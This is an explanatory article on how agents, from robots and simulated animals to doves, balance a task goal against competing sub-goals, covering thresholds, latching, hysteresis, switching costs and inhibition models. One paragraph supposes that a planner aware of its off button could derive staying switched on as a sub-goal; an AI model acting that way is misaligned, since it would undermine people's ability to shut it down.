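# Priority stability in agents: how a task goal holds up against competing sub-goals

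## The problem of choosing what to do next

In robotics, artificial intelligence and the study of animal behaviour, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings to bring something about. Foraging birds, delivery robots and language models that work through a long series of commands are all agents. Nearly all agents have several things to do but can do only one at a time. Action selection means deciding which of several incompatible activities to perform now. The encyclopedia entry *Natural action selection, modeling* (Seth and Bryson, 2009) describes it as deciding "what to do next" and lists what a mechanism for it would need: signals about the agent's inner state and surroundings, some measure of how urgent each available action is, a way to use that measure to settle conflicts between actions, and an output that allows the winning action and blocks the rest.

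An agent usually has to choose what to do more than once, because most activities take time and circumstances change while it is busy. It may finish nothing if it starts afresh at every change, or run out of fuel with the job half done if it ignores them all. Priority stability is the degree to which the goal controlling an agent changes only for good reason.

Consider a robot that delivers post in an office building. Its battery holds 100 units of charge. The only charger is in the post room, and the trip there from the farthest office uses 30 units. The robot must not run into people in the corridors. Any staff member can switch it off with a button on its back.

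A mail robot's task goal, the goal that its makers built, trained or instructed it to achieve, is to deliver the post. Other goals come and go while it does this. When somebody steps out of a doorway, the robot stops without consulting any plan. Keeping clear of that person is a reactive sub-goal, one that a present condition switches on. If the letter is for the third floor, calling the lift is an instrumental sub-goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Each goal has a priority, meaning its weight in determining the robot's behaviour at a given moment, relative to the other goals. Avoiding people has almost no priority in an empty corridor but overrides everything when a person appears. If the robot halts for a passer-by and then carries on to the third floor, the goal in control has changed twice, but the robot's priorities are still stable because both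 changes had a good reason.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a robot much like this one, with wheels and a charging dock. The model received camera images and a map, then chose one action at a time (drive, dock, check the battery, send a message), seeing the result of each before choosing the next. The full job was to bring somebody butter and return to the dock. Across six tasks, the best model averaged a 40% completion rate, compared with 95% for people steering the same robot. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

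### Two routes to the charger

Recharging can be a reactive or an instrumental sub-goal, depending on what inside the robot produces it. Suppose the battery holds 50 units and the robot has a letter for the farthest office, a round trip of 60 units. If a rule sends the robot to the charger whenever the charge falls to 30, it turns back two-thirds of the way to the office with the letter still on board and docks with 10 units left. If the robot instead has a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions before the robot moves, the planner schedules a recharge before the delivery because the trip takes more than 50 units. The robot uses the same charger in the same way in both cases, but if someone cancels the letter, the rule still sends it to charge at 30, whereas the planner no longer schedules a recharge.

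In *Motivations for MADbot*, Coddington tried both arrangements on a simplified Mars rover with a battery of 100 units. In the reactive version, the planner had no model of the battery. A separate component monitored the charge and issued a goal to recharge once the level fell below 40. In the worked example, one drive left the charge at exactly 40, which did not trigger the goal, and the next drive took it to 30 before the goal appeared. The planner then often put the recharge at the end of the new plan, so the rover could run out of power before reaching that step.

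Her second version included the battery in the planner's description of each action. The rover could drive somewhere only if the charge left afterwards would still be above the threshold, so the planner had to insert recharges where needed. This closed the gap but made planning much harder. When the battery and three other needs were included, one planner reported that no plan existed, another timed out after thirty minutes, and the only one to succeed produced a plan with redundant steps. As a compromise, Coddington suggested giving the planner the needs whose neglect would cripple the rover, such as charge, and leaving the milder ones to thresholds. Working robots also vary in what their planners cover. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018), some model resources such as the battery and some do not, and the surrounding system handles whatever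 the planning model omits.

A reactive rule also needs a sensible threshold. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, derive a lower limit for simulated animals that have to walk to their food. The trigger level δ must cover the longest possible journey:

δ ≥ (d_max / d_mov) × e

Here d_max is the greatest distance to a source, d_mov the distance the agent covers in one time step, and e the energy it uses per step. In their simulated world the limit was (424 / 2) × 0.1, or 21.2 units. The limit is higher when the agent has several vital needs, because it may have to meet the others first. The same reasoning gives the post robot its threshold of 30. A higher threshold is safer but wastes time at the charger. *Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Persistent Tasks* (2021) starts from the intuition that robots should recharge at the last moment before the battery might die,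 so the problem becomes predicting that moment.

The distinction between the two sub-goals depends on what the agent contains, not on what its designer intended. The designer presumably wrote the rule "recharge at 30" for the sake of the post. But the robot contains no link from the rule to the post, so nothing in it can weaken the rule when the post stops mattering. An instrumental sub-goal does have that link. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, say that such a goal has derivative importance, which depends both on how much the larger goal matters and on whether the agent has other means to reach it. A means to a very important goal can therefore be unimportant if the agent has several other ways to reach that goal.

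If a planner knows about the robot's off button, it can derive staying switched on as an instrumental sub-goal in the same way as staying charged, since a robot that is off delivers nothing. The thesis of instrumental convergence generalises this step to agents with very different final goals. A designer can also give a robot a goal that favours shutdown. After a failed action, Coddington's rover acquires a goal to reach a safe state, which she says might involve, for example, turning the power off.

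### Urgency, ranking and goal

On Monday the robot carries a letter past the open door of the post room and delivers it. On Tuesday, carrying a similar letter along the same corridor, it turns into the post room and docks. At least three quite different things could have happened in between.

If the robot's charge was 70 on Monday and 28 on Tuesday, the competing goal of recharging has become more urgent, though nothing else about the robot has changed. Beaudoin and Sloman define urgency in terms of time. At a quarter to five, catching the five o'clock train has a "terminal urgency" of fifteen minutes, because after that it is too late. Urgency is gradual for a student who loses five points for each day a paper is late. A draining battery is more like the train than the late paper.

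Suppose instead that the charge was 28 on both days, but the office manager changed a setting overnight, so that a delivery in progress outranked recharging on Monday but not on Tuesday. The setting changed the ranking, the standing order that determines which goal gives way when two are active at once. Coddington separates urgency from ranking by giving every motivation two numbers. Its "value" follows the state of the rover, falling as the battery drains. Its "importance" resolves conflicts between motivations, so that a rover with a low battery recharges before it photographs an interesting rock. She lets importance vary with the situation, so the ranking can change while the rover is at work.

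The last possibility is that delivering post is no longer the robot's goal. Somebody may have reassigned it to guard the post room, or its behaviour may have moved away from the assigned goal during a long job without any reassignment. Researchers on language-model agents call the second case goal drift.

An observer in the corridor sees the robot dock in every case. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* uses Seth's distinction between behaviour, the observable interaction of an agent with its surroundings, and mechanism, the structure inside the agent that supports it. Docking is behaviour, so to learn about the mechanism the observer has to change something. The observer could charge the battery to 100 and clear the corridor. If the letter is still in the tray an hour later, the delivery goal has probably gone. If the robot sets off with the letter, the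 goal has survived, and the remaining question is whether urgency or ranking changed. The observer could answer that by running the battery down to Monday's level and repeating Monday's trip.

Without such a test, it is easy to misread a robot's behavior. In one trial that Sharrock and colleagues describe, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and docked six seconds later, before the recipient could have taken it. They class the mistake as a failure of social understanding because the model did not wait for the person to confirm. Every trial began with sufficient charge, and returning to the dock was part of the task, so the mistake does not need a competing goal to explain it, though a bystander might well conclude that the robot had put charging ahead of delivery.

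An interrupted agent also has to choose what to do with its old goal. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that an interruption may lead an agent to modify, suspend or abandon an activity. In Coddington's rover, the original goals remain paramount, and a pressing need suppresses the plan only temporarily. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, connect the choice to two types of goal. An agent drops an achievement goal, such as delivering a letter, once it has reached the desired state, whereas a maintenance goal, such as always keeping enough charge for the rover to return to its base, has no such end. They argue that if the agent can foresee that pursuing an achievement goal will break a maintenance goal, it is rational to suspend or abort the achievement goal beforehand. Abandoning a goal for good can also be right, as in Beaudoin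 and Sloman's example of a robot nursemaid whose goal of saving a baby has lost its point because the baby has died. An agent that kept trying would be constant, but it would score badly on priority stability, which requires a change when there is good reason for one.

### Too little persistence and too much

The obvious remedy is a fixed ranking: people first, then the battery, then the post. Rohlfshagen and Bryson defend this kind of order with the example of an office robot that makes tea. They argue that staying in working order should rank above making tea, because a robot that cannot move or handle things cannot make tea either. Yet the lower-ranked activities are typically the ones that "define and justify the agent's mission". A robot that kept its battery full and never delivered a letter would follow the ranking at every moment and still be useless. Rohlfshagen and Bryson therefore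 judge their agents largely by how often they carry out the lowest-ranked activities.

A ranking of this sort can fail in two opposite ways. The agent may dither, switching between goals so often that the losses from switching cancel its progress on each. It may also persist too much, where persistence means staying with an activity after a rival has become equally or slightly more urgent. Some persistence is useful because each switch uses time or energy or loses progress, but too much keeps the agent working on something that is no longer worthwhile.

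The post robot shows how an agent can dither under a fixed ranking. At 30 units of charge, the recharging rule applies and the robot docks. At 31, the rule no longer applies, so delivery becomes the highest-ranked active goal. The robot goes back into the corridor, drops to 30 and turns round. It follows the ranking throughout, because the ranking determines which active goal takes priority but doesn't specify when a goal becomes active or inactive.

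Rohlfshagen and Bryson tested this with simulated animals that ranked eating and drinking above grooming one another and exploring. The ranking was the same in every condition. In the first version, an activity stopped as soon as the need behind it returned to the level that had triggered it. Over 5,000 time steps, these agents ate and drank about 440 times each, on average, and never groomed or explored. They spent the time going back and forth between food and water, which the experimenters had placed as far apart as possible. Adding a latch fixed this when the latch kept each activity in control until the need reached a second, sufficiently higher level of satisfaction. With the widest gap tested between the two levels, the agents groomed 468 times and explored 2,037 times.

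The latch then produced the opposite failure. When the experimenters drove an agent away from its food or grooming partner before it had finished, it looked for another, no matter how close it was to being satisfied. Rohlfshagen and Bryson describe an animal that pursues a new partner for five minutes when five more seconds of grooming would have been enough. Similarly, the post robot would cross the building to a second charger for its last two units while the letter waits in the tray. With five interruptions per activity, grooming fell from 468 to 1 and exploring from 2,037 to 0, so the mission did no better than it had under dithering.

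That was a harsh test, since the interrupted agents had to leave and the next source was always far away. In a second world, the experimenters scattered the sources at random, and new ones appeared as old ones ran out. There the agents with the widest latch groomed 452 times and explored 689 times despite frequent interruptions. Rohlfshagen and Bryson attribute the difference between the two worlds to the greater number of opportunities in the second. The agents without a latch had the same opportunities but again never groomed or explored.

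## Dithering and the cost of switching

An agent could always serve its most urgent need instead of following a fixed ranking. Under this rule, an animal eats when it is hungrier than it is thirsty, and otherwise drinks. But eating reduces hunger, so an animal that is only slightly hungrier than it is thirsty switches to drinking after a few mouthfuls, then back to eating after a few sips. It switches fastest when the two needs are nearly equal, and the rule keeps bringing them back to that state.

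### When switching is free

Switching constantly between goals isn't always a fault. *Optimal foraging for multiple nutrients in an unpredictable environment* (Houston, Higginson and McNamara, 2011) considers an animal that needs two nutrients, can eat two foods that contain them in different proportions, and may have to stop eating at any moment. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) summarises the result. The animal should start with whichever food is richer in the nutrient it lacks most. Once its deficits reach a certain balance, it should eat both foods in the proportion that keeps them there.

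Marshall and colleagues simplify this to food and water, which each serve one need, work equally fast and matter equally. The animal should then serve the larger deficit until the two are equal, and after that serve both at the same rate. If it can't eat and drink at once, it can get the same result by alternating as fast as possible. So when switching carries no penalty, always serving the most urgent need is optimal, even if that means rapid alternation.

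A little algebra shows why. Call the two deficits x₁ and x₂, and suppose that when something interrupts the animal it pays a penalty of x₁² + x₂². Squaring makes a large deficit disproportionately bad: cutting a deficit from 10 to 9 saves 19 points, while cutting one from 5 to 4 saves only 9. If S is the sum of the deficits and D is the difference between them, the same penalty is

x₁² + x₂² = ½(S² + D²)

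When switching is free, the animal removes one unit per step whichever need it serves, so S always falls at the same rate. The animal can influence only D, and serving the larger need keeps D as close to zero as possible. This holds at every moment, so the animal doesn't need to know when the interruption will come.

The argument fails when the animal has to walk between food and water, because S does not fall during the walk. Each switch that keeps D small therefore also delays the reduction of S.

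### A worked example

Suppose food and water lie T = 10 steps apart. Each step at a source removes one unit of the matching deficit, and deficits do not grow. The agent leaves a source when the deficit it is reducing has dropped B units below the other.

After the first visit, the agent always arrives with the need it is about to serve B units above the other. It stays until that need is B units below, which takes 2B steps and removes 2B units. Then it walks for T steps. The share of its time that it spends eating or drinking is therefore

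2B / (2B + T)

Because needs are measured in whole units, an agent with B = 1 follows the greedy rule and leaves as soon as the other need is larger. It spends two steps at a source for every ten travelling, so only 17% of its time is productive. At B = 20, 80% of its time is productive.

The table also includes two measures of neglect. The first is the time the agent spends away from a source between visits, 2B + 2T steps. The second is the squared penalty after 100 steps for an agent that starts at the food with both deficits at 100.

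| B | Steps per visit | Productive share | Steps away from each source | Penalty after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17% | 22 | 16,745 |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 30 | 11,250 |
| 20 | 40 | 80% | 60 | 7,200 |
| 50 | 100 | 91% | 120 | 6,100 |
| Never leaves the food | – | 100% | – | 10,000 |

The agent that never leaves the food loses no time to switching. By step 100 it has removed 100 units of deficit, compared with 80 for the agent with B = 20. But all 100 came off its hunger, and its thirst is unchanged. The agent with B = 20 has reduced both deficits to 60 and has the lower penalty.

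B = 50 does best in the last column because of when the interruption comes. If it comes at step 60, that agent has only just reached the water and its penalty is 12,500, against 11,300 for B = 20. So the best B depends on how soon an interruption is likely as well as on the distance. The example also favors large values of B because deficits stay constant while the agent is elsewhere. A real animal gets thirstier as it eats, and 120 steps away from water might kill it even if its average is good.

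The best policy here doesn't seem to have a simple formula. Marshall and colleagues simulated an animal in almost exactly this situation, varying the travel time and the rate of interruption, and searched for the best settings of one family of mechanisms. They did not determine the best policy for an animal that could follow any rule.

Animals do seem to respond to the cost of switching. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments on several species, including grasshoppers and locusts, in which moving the sources further apart led to longer visits and fewer switches. Foraging theory has a similar result, the marginal value theorem, which says that an animal using up a patch of food should leave when the patch yields less than it could get on average elsewhere, and should stay longer if the next patch is further away. In that case the animal leaves because the patch gets worse as it eats, whereas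 in the worked example the food stays just as good but the animal needs it less.

The theorem also assumes that other patches are within reach. *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints* (Guo and Hermundstad, 2026) drops that assumption. Its forager doesn't know whether any other food exists, and searching for it takes energy. The forager has to decide both when to leave and when to give up the search and go back.

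### The band of inaction

In the worked example, the agent does not switch while the gap between its needs stays within B. Economists have studied the same kind of band in firms, which usually have to pay to enter or leave a market. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, works out when a firm should enter and when it should leave if the price of its product follows a random walk, in which the next change is as likely to be up as down whatever the price did before.

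Suppose a mine costs 10 per tonne to run. Interest on the cost of opening it adds 2 per tonne, and interest on the cost of closing it is 1 per tonne. On a simple calculation, the owner should open the mine when the price reaches 12 and close it when the price falls to 9. Dixit shows that the owner should wait longer in both cases, opening at some price above 12 and closing at some price below 9.

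The owner waits longer because the future price is uncertain. If the owner opens at 12 and the price drops the next month, the money spent on opening is lost. An owner who waits can still open later if the price holds up. Dixit treats an idle mine and a working mine as options on each other, since the owner has the right to open an idle mine or close a working one. Using either right gives up its value, which adds to the cost of opening or closing.

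At a price of 11, whether the mine is working depends on past prices. It is working if the price was above the upper trigger more recently than it was below the lower one. This dependence on history, with separate thresholds for starting and stopping, is called hysteresis. In Dixit's numerical solutions, it is significant even when switching costs are small. It can make a firm look timid about investing and then stubborn about quitting. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms don't invest until prices are well above their long-run average cost, and that they stay in business through long periods of operating losses.

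The worked example had no uncertainty, so the only reason for a wide band was to spread each walk over a longer visit. By Dixit's argument, a wide band is also useful because the rival's lead may disappear by itself. Suppose the post robot is halfway to one office when a letter for another becomes slightly more urgent. If the staff often change their minds about what is urgent, the robot should wait for a bigger lead before switching than the walk alone would justify. This reason for waiting doesn't apply to a draining battery, because the charge won't recover until the robot docks.

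### Why separate scores fall short

In many designs for action selection, the agent scores every activity and performs the one with the highest score. The simplest way to add persistence is to give the current activity a bonus, which is effectively what B is in the worked example. This raises the question of whether the right bonus would make such a rule optimal.

Without switching costs, scoring is optimal for an important class of problems called bandit problems (after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine). In each period, a decision-maker chooses one of several options. The chosen option yields a reward and may change, while the others stay as they were. Future rewards count for less than present ones. Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that the best policy is to give each option a score, now known as the Gittins index, and always choose the option with the highest score. The index is the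 smallest lump sum the decision-maker would accept to give up the option for good. It is convenient because you can calculate it for each option without looking at the others.

In *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, Banks and Sundaram (1994) asked whether choosing the option with the highest score is still optimal when switching has a cost. If two options are otherwise identical, the one in use is better because keeping it avoids that cost, so they allowed each option one score for when it is in use and another for when it is idle. They proved that no such scoring method is optimal in every problem, even when every switch costs the same.

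A single number attached to the current option can't be right for every comparison, because the value of leaving depends on whether you might want to come back. If the alternative is a gamble, you may well return, so the cost of returning matters. That cost is irrelevant when the alternative is certain to be better, because you will never return.

Banks and Sundaram finish with a numerical example involving two ventures. Each switch costs 0.5, and each period of delay halves the value of a payment. A venture first pays an amount equal to its chance of success, then pays either 1 per period forever or nothing. The decision-maker is in venture A, which has a 3 in 17 chance of success, while venture B is idle and has a 27 in 50 chance.

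Staying with A for one period, and moving to B only if A fails, is worth about 0.592. Moving to B immediately is worth 0.58, so staying is better. But each venture's score, the steady income that would be equally good, is 0.300 for A in use and about 0.302 for B idle, so choosing the higher score would mean moving. B's score is too high for this choice because it is calculated as if a decision-maker who tries B and fails could go back to the steady income. Here they could only go back to A, which isn't worth the cost of returning.

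Following the scores in this case loses only about 2%, so the theorem is little reason to abandon them. But it means a designer can't set the right amount of persistence for an activity without knowing what it will compete against. Later work has recovered part of the method. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* builds on a 1996 proposal by Asawa and Teneketzis to give each option a "continuation index" and a "switching index", which together only partially describe optimal policies.

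### Dithering in simulated animals

Designers of simulated animals faced these problems in animals with many more than two needs. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational mechanisms for action selection*, built a test environment around a small animal that has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs, groom, sleep in its den and mate. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes the environment in detail. The animal usually misperceives anything that isn't right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

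One of the mechanisms Tyrrell tested was Pattie Maes's spreading-activation network, in which no central component chooses the behaviour. Each behaviour is a module with a list of conditions that must hold before it can run and a list of its effects. Modules pass activation to one another when the effects of one match the conditions of another. If the animal is thirsty and there's no water nearby, "drink" passes activation to "find water". Modules that would undo each other's conditions inhibit each other, and control goes to a highly active module whose conditions hold.

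Maes's network did badly. Bryson later wrote a controller that only pursued mates. The animal it controlled lived for less than half a day on average, but still mated more often than one controlled by the best version of Maes's network that Tyrrell could build.

Tyrrell (1994), in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, traced the failures to the network's rules for dividing activation among linked modules and to the feedback loops between them, which could lead to the wrong action. Bryson points out that the network also does not favour consummatory actions, which satisfy a need (such as eating), over appetitive ones, such as searching and approaching. An animal without that preference can dither, walking all the way to its food and then leaving to search for something else.

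Tyrrell's own mechanism extended a design by Rosenblatt and Payton in which every need feeds activation down through a hierarchy, and the animal chooses only at the level of single actions. This lets it pick an action that serves several needs moderately well. Tyrrell added penalties for appetitive actions, delay and uncertainty, so that the animal could prefer a small meal nearby to a large one far away and poorly remembered.

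A penalty for delay should also produce some persistence as a by-product. The animal can use the source where it is standing without delay but has to walk to the other, so it switches only when the other need is greater by enough to outweigh the walk. In the worked example's terms, B then grows with T, as it should.

Bryson's full controller, Edmund, relies on attention instead. It follows one branch of a plan at a time and ignores information that matters only to other branches, although it rechecks its top-level needs on every cycle. In Tyrrell's standard world, Edmund's animals averaged 9.12 matings, against 8.09 for Tyrrell's mechanism. When food was scarce, the figures were 8.17 and 4.77. Tyrrell's mechanism did better, by 13.38 to 11.23, in a variant where running and mating used less energy. These results are only weak evidence about persistence, because the two controllers differ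 in many ways. Bryson also tuned six of Edmund's thresholds in the same environment, which raised Edmund's average by 25%.

The animal's perception is so poor that it often detects predators that aren't there. If it gives these alarms too much priority, they disrupt its behaviour so badly that it mates less, but if it gives them too little, it dies young. Bryson ran many simulations with randomly chosen thresholds and tried to find the best values by linear regression on the results. This failed because the thresholds' effects were neither linear nor independent. She then retested the settings of the few most successful animals out of 4,400 trials. Edmund also prevents checks for predators from crowding out other behaviour. After the animal has looked around, it can't run that behaviour again for at least five cycles, so that something else can run.

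A designer can also build persistence in directly. In a model that Ludlow published in 1976, as Marshall and colleagues describe it, the current activity inhibits all the others until one of them exceeds the inhibition and takes over. If the inhibition is 1.2 times the strength of the current activity, a rival has to exceed 60 to replace an activity with a strength of 50. A larger multiple makes the animal more persistent. Unlike a fixed B, this margin shrinks as the needs do. At a strength of 5, the rival needs a lead of only 1, so an animal that has nearly satisfied both needs could begin to dither again.

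Some activities can run at the same time, so an agent doesn't have to switch between them. Bryson mentions a 1996 design by Blumberg that sorts behaviours into classes that don't compete for the same physical resources. A simulated dog, for example, can express joy or woe through its gait while it walks.

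## How animals stay with one activity

Biologists were explaining how animals choose between activities long before anyone simulated an animal. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), arranged an animal's drives in a hierarchy. In the male stickleback, a small fish, the drive to reproduce is at the top. Fighting, nest building, courtship and care of the eggs come below it, and each controls more specific movements. Fighting, for example, controls chasing and biting. Activities on the same level inhibit one another, so the fish doesn't court a female while it is biting a rival.

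Konrad Lorenz's model of drives lacked this inhibition. *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics* (Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues, 2020) summarises the model as giving each action its own reservoir of "energy" and a valve that releases the action when the energy passes a threshold. This could explain why an animal becomes readier to do something it hasn't done for a while, but nothing in the model prevents two valves from opening at the same time.

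Inhibition also helps to explain displacement activities, which are behaviours unrelated to either of two conflicting drives. Where the territories of two male sticklebacks meet, each male is about as ready to attack as to flee. He may instead stand on his head and dig in the sand as if building a nest. Tinbergen at first thought that the blocked drives spilled over into digging. Later ethologists suggested disinhibition instead: attack and flight inhibit each other, so neither is strong enough to keep suppressing the weaker drive to dig.

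In the 1970s David McFarland applied disinhibition to ordinary switching between activities. A hungry dove that is also slightly thirsty may eat for a while, drink, and go back to eating. It may stop eating because the two drives compete and its thirst has grown stronger than its hunger. But feeding may also pause by itself and let the bird drink until feeding resumes. McFarland called this time-sharing, because the dominant activity determines when the other can occur. An experimenter can test for it by making the bird thirstier, which should make it start drinking sooner only if the drives compete.

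When a dove time-shares, feeding remains its main goal even while it drinks, so counting how often it switches between the two would make its priorities look less stable than they are.

In *The cost of changing from one activity to another*, Larkin and McFarland (1978) studied how doves divide their time between food and water when moving between the two is harder. Marshall and colleagues cite this experiment, among others, as evidence that visits last longer when the distance is greater. This counts against a fixed margin like B in the worked example, which gives visits of the same length at any distance, so something in the bird has to change as switching gets harder.

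### Two ways to favour the current activity

In Ludlow's model, the current activity holds its rivals down, so that a rival may need, say, 1.2 times its strength to take over. Houston and Sumida (1985) proposed that the current activity builds itself up instead. In their model, the tendency to eat, v, is the animal's food deficit x plus a feedback term f:

v = x + f

The feedback grows as eating reduces the deficit, and it fades in proportion to its own size. If the animal eats at rate g, the feedback changes at the rate

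ḟ = βg − αf

The dot means "rate of change". β sets the strength of the feedback, and α sets how quickly it settles. During a long meal, f levels off at βg/α. When the animal stops eating, g is zero and f decays toward zero.

In one illustration, Marshall and colleagues use values equivalent to g = 0.2, β = 2 and α = 1. At the start of a meal, the feedback grows by 0.4 per unit of time while the deficit falls by only 0.2, so the tendency to eat rises at first, much as the first mouthfuls of a meal can increase appetite. Later the feedback levels off at 0.4 and the tendency falls along with the deficit. Once any feedback from the last drink has faded, the animal leaves for water when its thirst exceeds its hunger by 0.4. The feedback acts like the bonus B, except that the animal has to eat for a while before it gets the full amount.

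Houston and Sumida also wanted to explain which activity an animal takes up after an interruption of variable length. Suppose the interruption comes when thirst exceeds hunger by 0.2 and the feedback for eating is at 0.4. The feedback takes about 0.7 units of time to fade to 0.2. The animal goes back to its food if the interruption is shorter than that, and goes to the water if it is longer. Houston and Sumida concluded that Ludlow's model explained the data on interruptions as well as theirs did.

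The two models are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone because an observer sees only which activity wins. At a hunger of 50, an animal with a feedback of 10 switches at the same level of thirst as Ludlow's animal with a multiple of 1.2. In principle, the models should predict different switching points as the needs shrink, because Ludlow's margin shrinks with them and the feedback doesn't. But an experimenter can't measure either margin directly in a dove, and can usually adjust the settings of either model to fit the dove's visits.

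### Adding cross-inhibition

Marshall and colleagues asked which mechanism would serve an animal best, instead of which one fits its behaviour. They started from Houston and Sumida's model and added cross-inhibition, an arrangement in which each motivation suppresses its rival in proportion to its own strength. In Ludlow's model, by contrast, only the current activity does the suppressing. If v₁ is the motivation to eat, x₁ the food deficit and v₂ the motivation to drink, then

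v̇₁ = c₁ẋ₁ + c₂x₁ + c₃v₁ + c₄v₂

The equation for drinking is the same with the subscripts swapped. The animal always heads for the source that matches its stronger motivation.

The first term links motivation to progress. If c₁ is 1 and the other coefficients are 0, motivation falls as fast as the deficit, and the animal follows the greedy rule, which is optimal only when switching has no penalty. Positive feedback lowers c₁, which equals 1 − β. When c₁ is −1, each unit of food adds one unit to the motivation to eat.

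In the next two terms, c₂ is positive, so a deficit raises motivation even while the deficit isn't changing, and c₃ is negative, so motivation decays in proportion to its own level. Marshall and colleagues keep the two coefficients equal in size, as Houston and Sumida's model requires. As a result, without a competing motivation, the motivation of an animal that isn't eating settles at the level of its deficit.

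The last term is the new one. When c₄ is negative, a strong motivation to drink reduces the motivation to eat. Marshall and colleagues also allowed positive values, which would make the two motivations strengthen each other.

Each simulated animal started halfway between food and water with slightly unequal deficits, because equal ones would have given it no reason to go either way. While it walked, its deficits stayed the same but its motivations kept changing. The score was the squared-deficit penalty from the worked example, averaged over the possible interruption times and weighted by their probability. Marshall and colleagues varied both the walking time and the interruption rate over a tenfold range. For every combination, the best setting they found had a negative c₄ larger in magnitude than c₃, which means inhibition was stronger than decay.

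Subtracting one equation from the other shows why this matters. Let d be the rate of decay (−c₃), w the strength of inhibition (−c₄) and G the gap v₁ − v₂ between the two motivations. Then

Ġ = c₁(ẋ₁ − ẋ₂) + d(x₁ − x₂) + (w − d)G

If inhibition exceeds decay, the last term widens any gap between the motivations. If decay exceeds inhibition, the gap shrinks and the motivations stay close enough that a few mouthfuls can change which is stronger.

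Marshall and colleagues illustrate both cases with an animal that isn't eating or drinking and has both deficits at 10. The decay rate is 2 and c₁ is zero. When inhibition is 1, both motivations settle at about 6.7. When inhibition is 3, a gap of 0.1 between them grows to about 2 within three units of time and keeps growing until one motivation is at 10 and the other at zero.

We can use the same values to work out when an animal that has started eating would stop. If the deficits change slowly, the motivation to eat stays close to hunger. The motivation to drink stays at zero until 2 times thirst exceeds 3 times hunger, so thirst must exceed one and a half times hunger before drinking can take over. Under these conditions, w/d plays the same role as the multiple in Ludlow's model.

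Cross-inhibition may also help to explain the longer visits. The motivations keep changing while the animal walks, so the gap in favour of its destination can grow on the way. Until the gap reaches its limit, a longer walk would produce a larger gap on arrival and therefore a longer visit, without the animal having to measure the distance.

The best setting varied unpredictably with walking time and interruption rate, but this made little difference to the score. Every setting with c₁ below 1, c₃ below zero and c₄ below c₃ scored within 3% of the best one found, while the best and worst settings overall differed by more than 12% on average. An animal could therefore do well in many environments without precise tuning. This is an advantage over a fixed bonus, which has to suit the distance and the likely time of interruption.

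The 12% figure compares the best setting with the worst, which may be very bad. It doesn't measure how much an animal with well-tuned positive feedback would gain from cross-inhibition. Like the worked example, the simulation somewhat favours persistence, because neglected deficits don't grow.

### When inhibition is too weak or too strong

The equations above are linear, so doubling a motivation always doubles its effect, whereas the response of real neurons levels off. In *Inhibition and excitation shape activity selection*, Bose, Reina and Marshall (2019) studied a circuit whose responses also level off. Two units represent the motivations for two foods. Each excites itself, and both excite a third unit that inhibits them in return. They looked for bifurcations, which are parameter values where there is a change in the states the circuit can settle into.

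They set the walk between the foods at four units of time and the chance of interruption at 5% per unit. When they kept self-excitation as strong as inhibition and increased both, the animal with equal starting deficits went through four regimes:

| Strength of inhibition | The two motivations | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | Return to equality | Poor |
| 0.57 to 1.9 | One stays ahead | Better |
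| 1.9 to about 3.5 | One stays ahead, by a lead that rises and falls | Best |
| Above about 3.5 | Return to equality | Much worse |

When the motivations keep returning to equality, the circuit is in deadlock. The animal still moves, because noise and small changes in its deficits briefly make one motivation stronger, but it dithers. In one comparison, the circuit went into deadlock when Bose and colleagues doubled self-excitation relative to inhibition. On average over 1,000 simulations, the animal changed its mind in less time than it needed to walk from one food to the other.

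In the best regime, one motivation's lead over the other rises and falls, regularly bringing the two close together. If the animal has eaten enough by then, the other motivation takes over; otherwise the lead grows again and the animal keeps eating. This gives the animal repeated chances to switch without keeping it at the point where it would dither.

Inhibition can therefore be too strong as well as too weak, which the simpler model did not show. The circuits differ in several ways, so it isn't clear that any single difference explains this. One likely reason is that the third unit inhibits both motivations, including the one that is currently stronger.

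Some settings also produced extreme persistence. When self-excitation was one and a half times inhibition and the initial difference between the deficits was large enough, the animal ate only one food for the whole session, even after it had completely removed the corresponding deficit. Its penalty was still low because sessions lasted at most 91 units of time. Bose and colleagues point out that the same behaviour would be harmful over a longer period.

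Deadlock looks different in a robot that blends its goals. In *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations*, Reverdy and Koditschek (2017) modelled a robot that has to keep visiting two places in turn. Its motivation to visit each place grows as it moves away from that place. The two motivations inhibit each other through a rule that biologists derived from honeybee swarms, where bees committed to one nest site use physical contact to make supporters of other sites give up. The robot follows the average of the pulls towards the two places, weighted by its motivations. If the motivations are equal, the pulls cancel halfway between the places and the robot stops there.

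A parameter sets the gain of the feedback from the robot's position to its motivations. Above a critical value of this parameter, the robot settles into deadlock, and below it the robot alternates between the two places indefinitely. The critical value is about 0.092 when urgency follows position without delay. In simulations, the robot usually went back to alternating even after a large disturbance.

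Deadlock can be useful when an agent has to choose only once. Reverdy and Koditschek cite a study in which the honeybee rule left a swarm undecided when all the sites were equally poor, which kept it from committing too early. Waiting doesn't help an animal that is both hungry and thirsty, because it still has to meet both needs.

Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues describe switching between eating and drinking as the movement of a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each motivation. As thirst grows, the valley for drinking deepens relative to the one for eating. Eventually the valley for eating disappears and the ball rolls into the valley for drinking. This kind of switch corresponds to competition. Random jolts can also knock the ball over the ridge while both valleys still exist. The researchers compare this to time-sharing, because the animal alternates between activities in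 bouts of a steady average length although neither need has changed.

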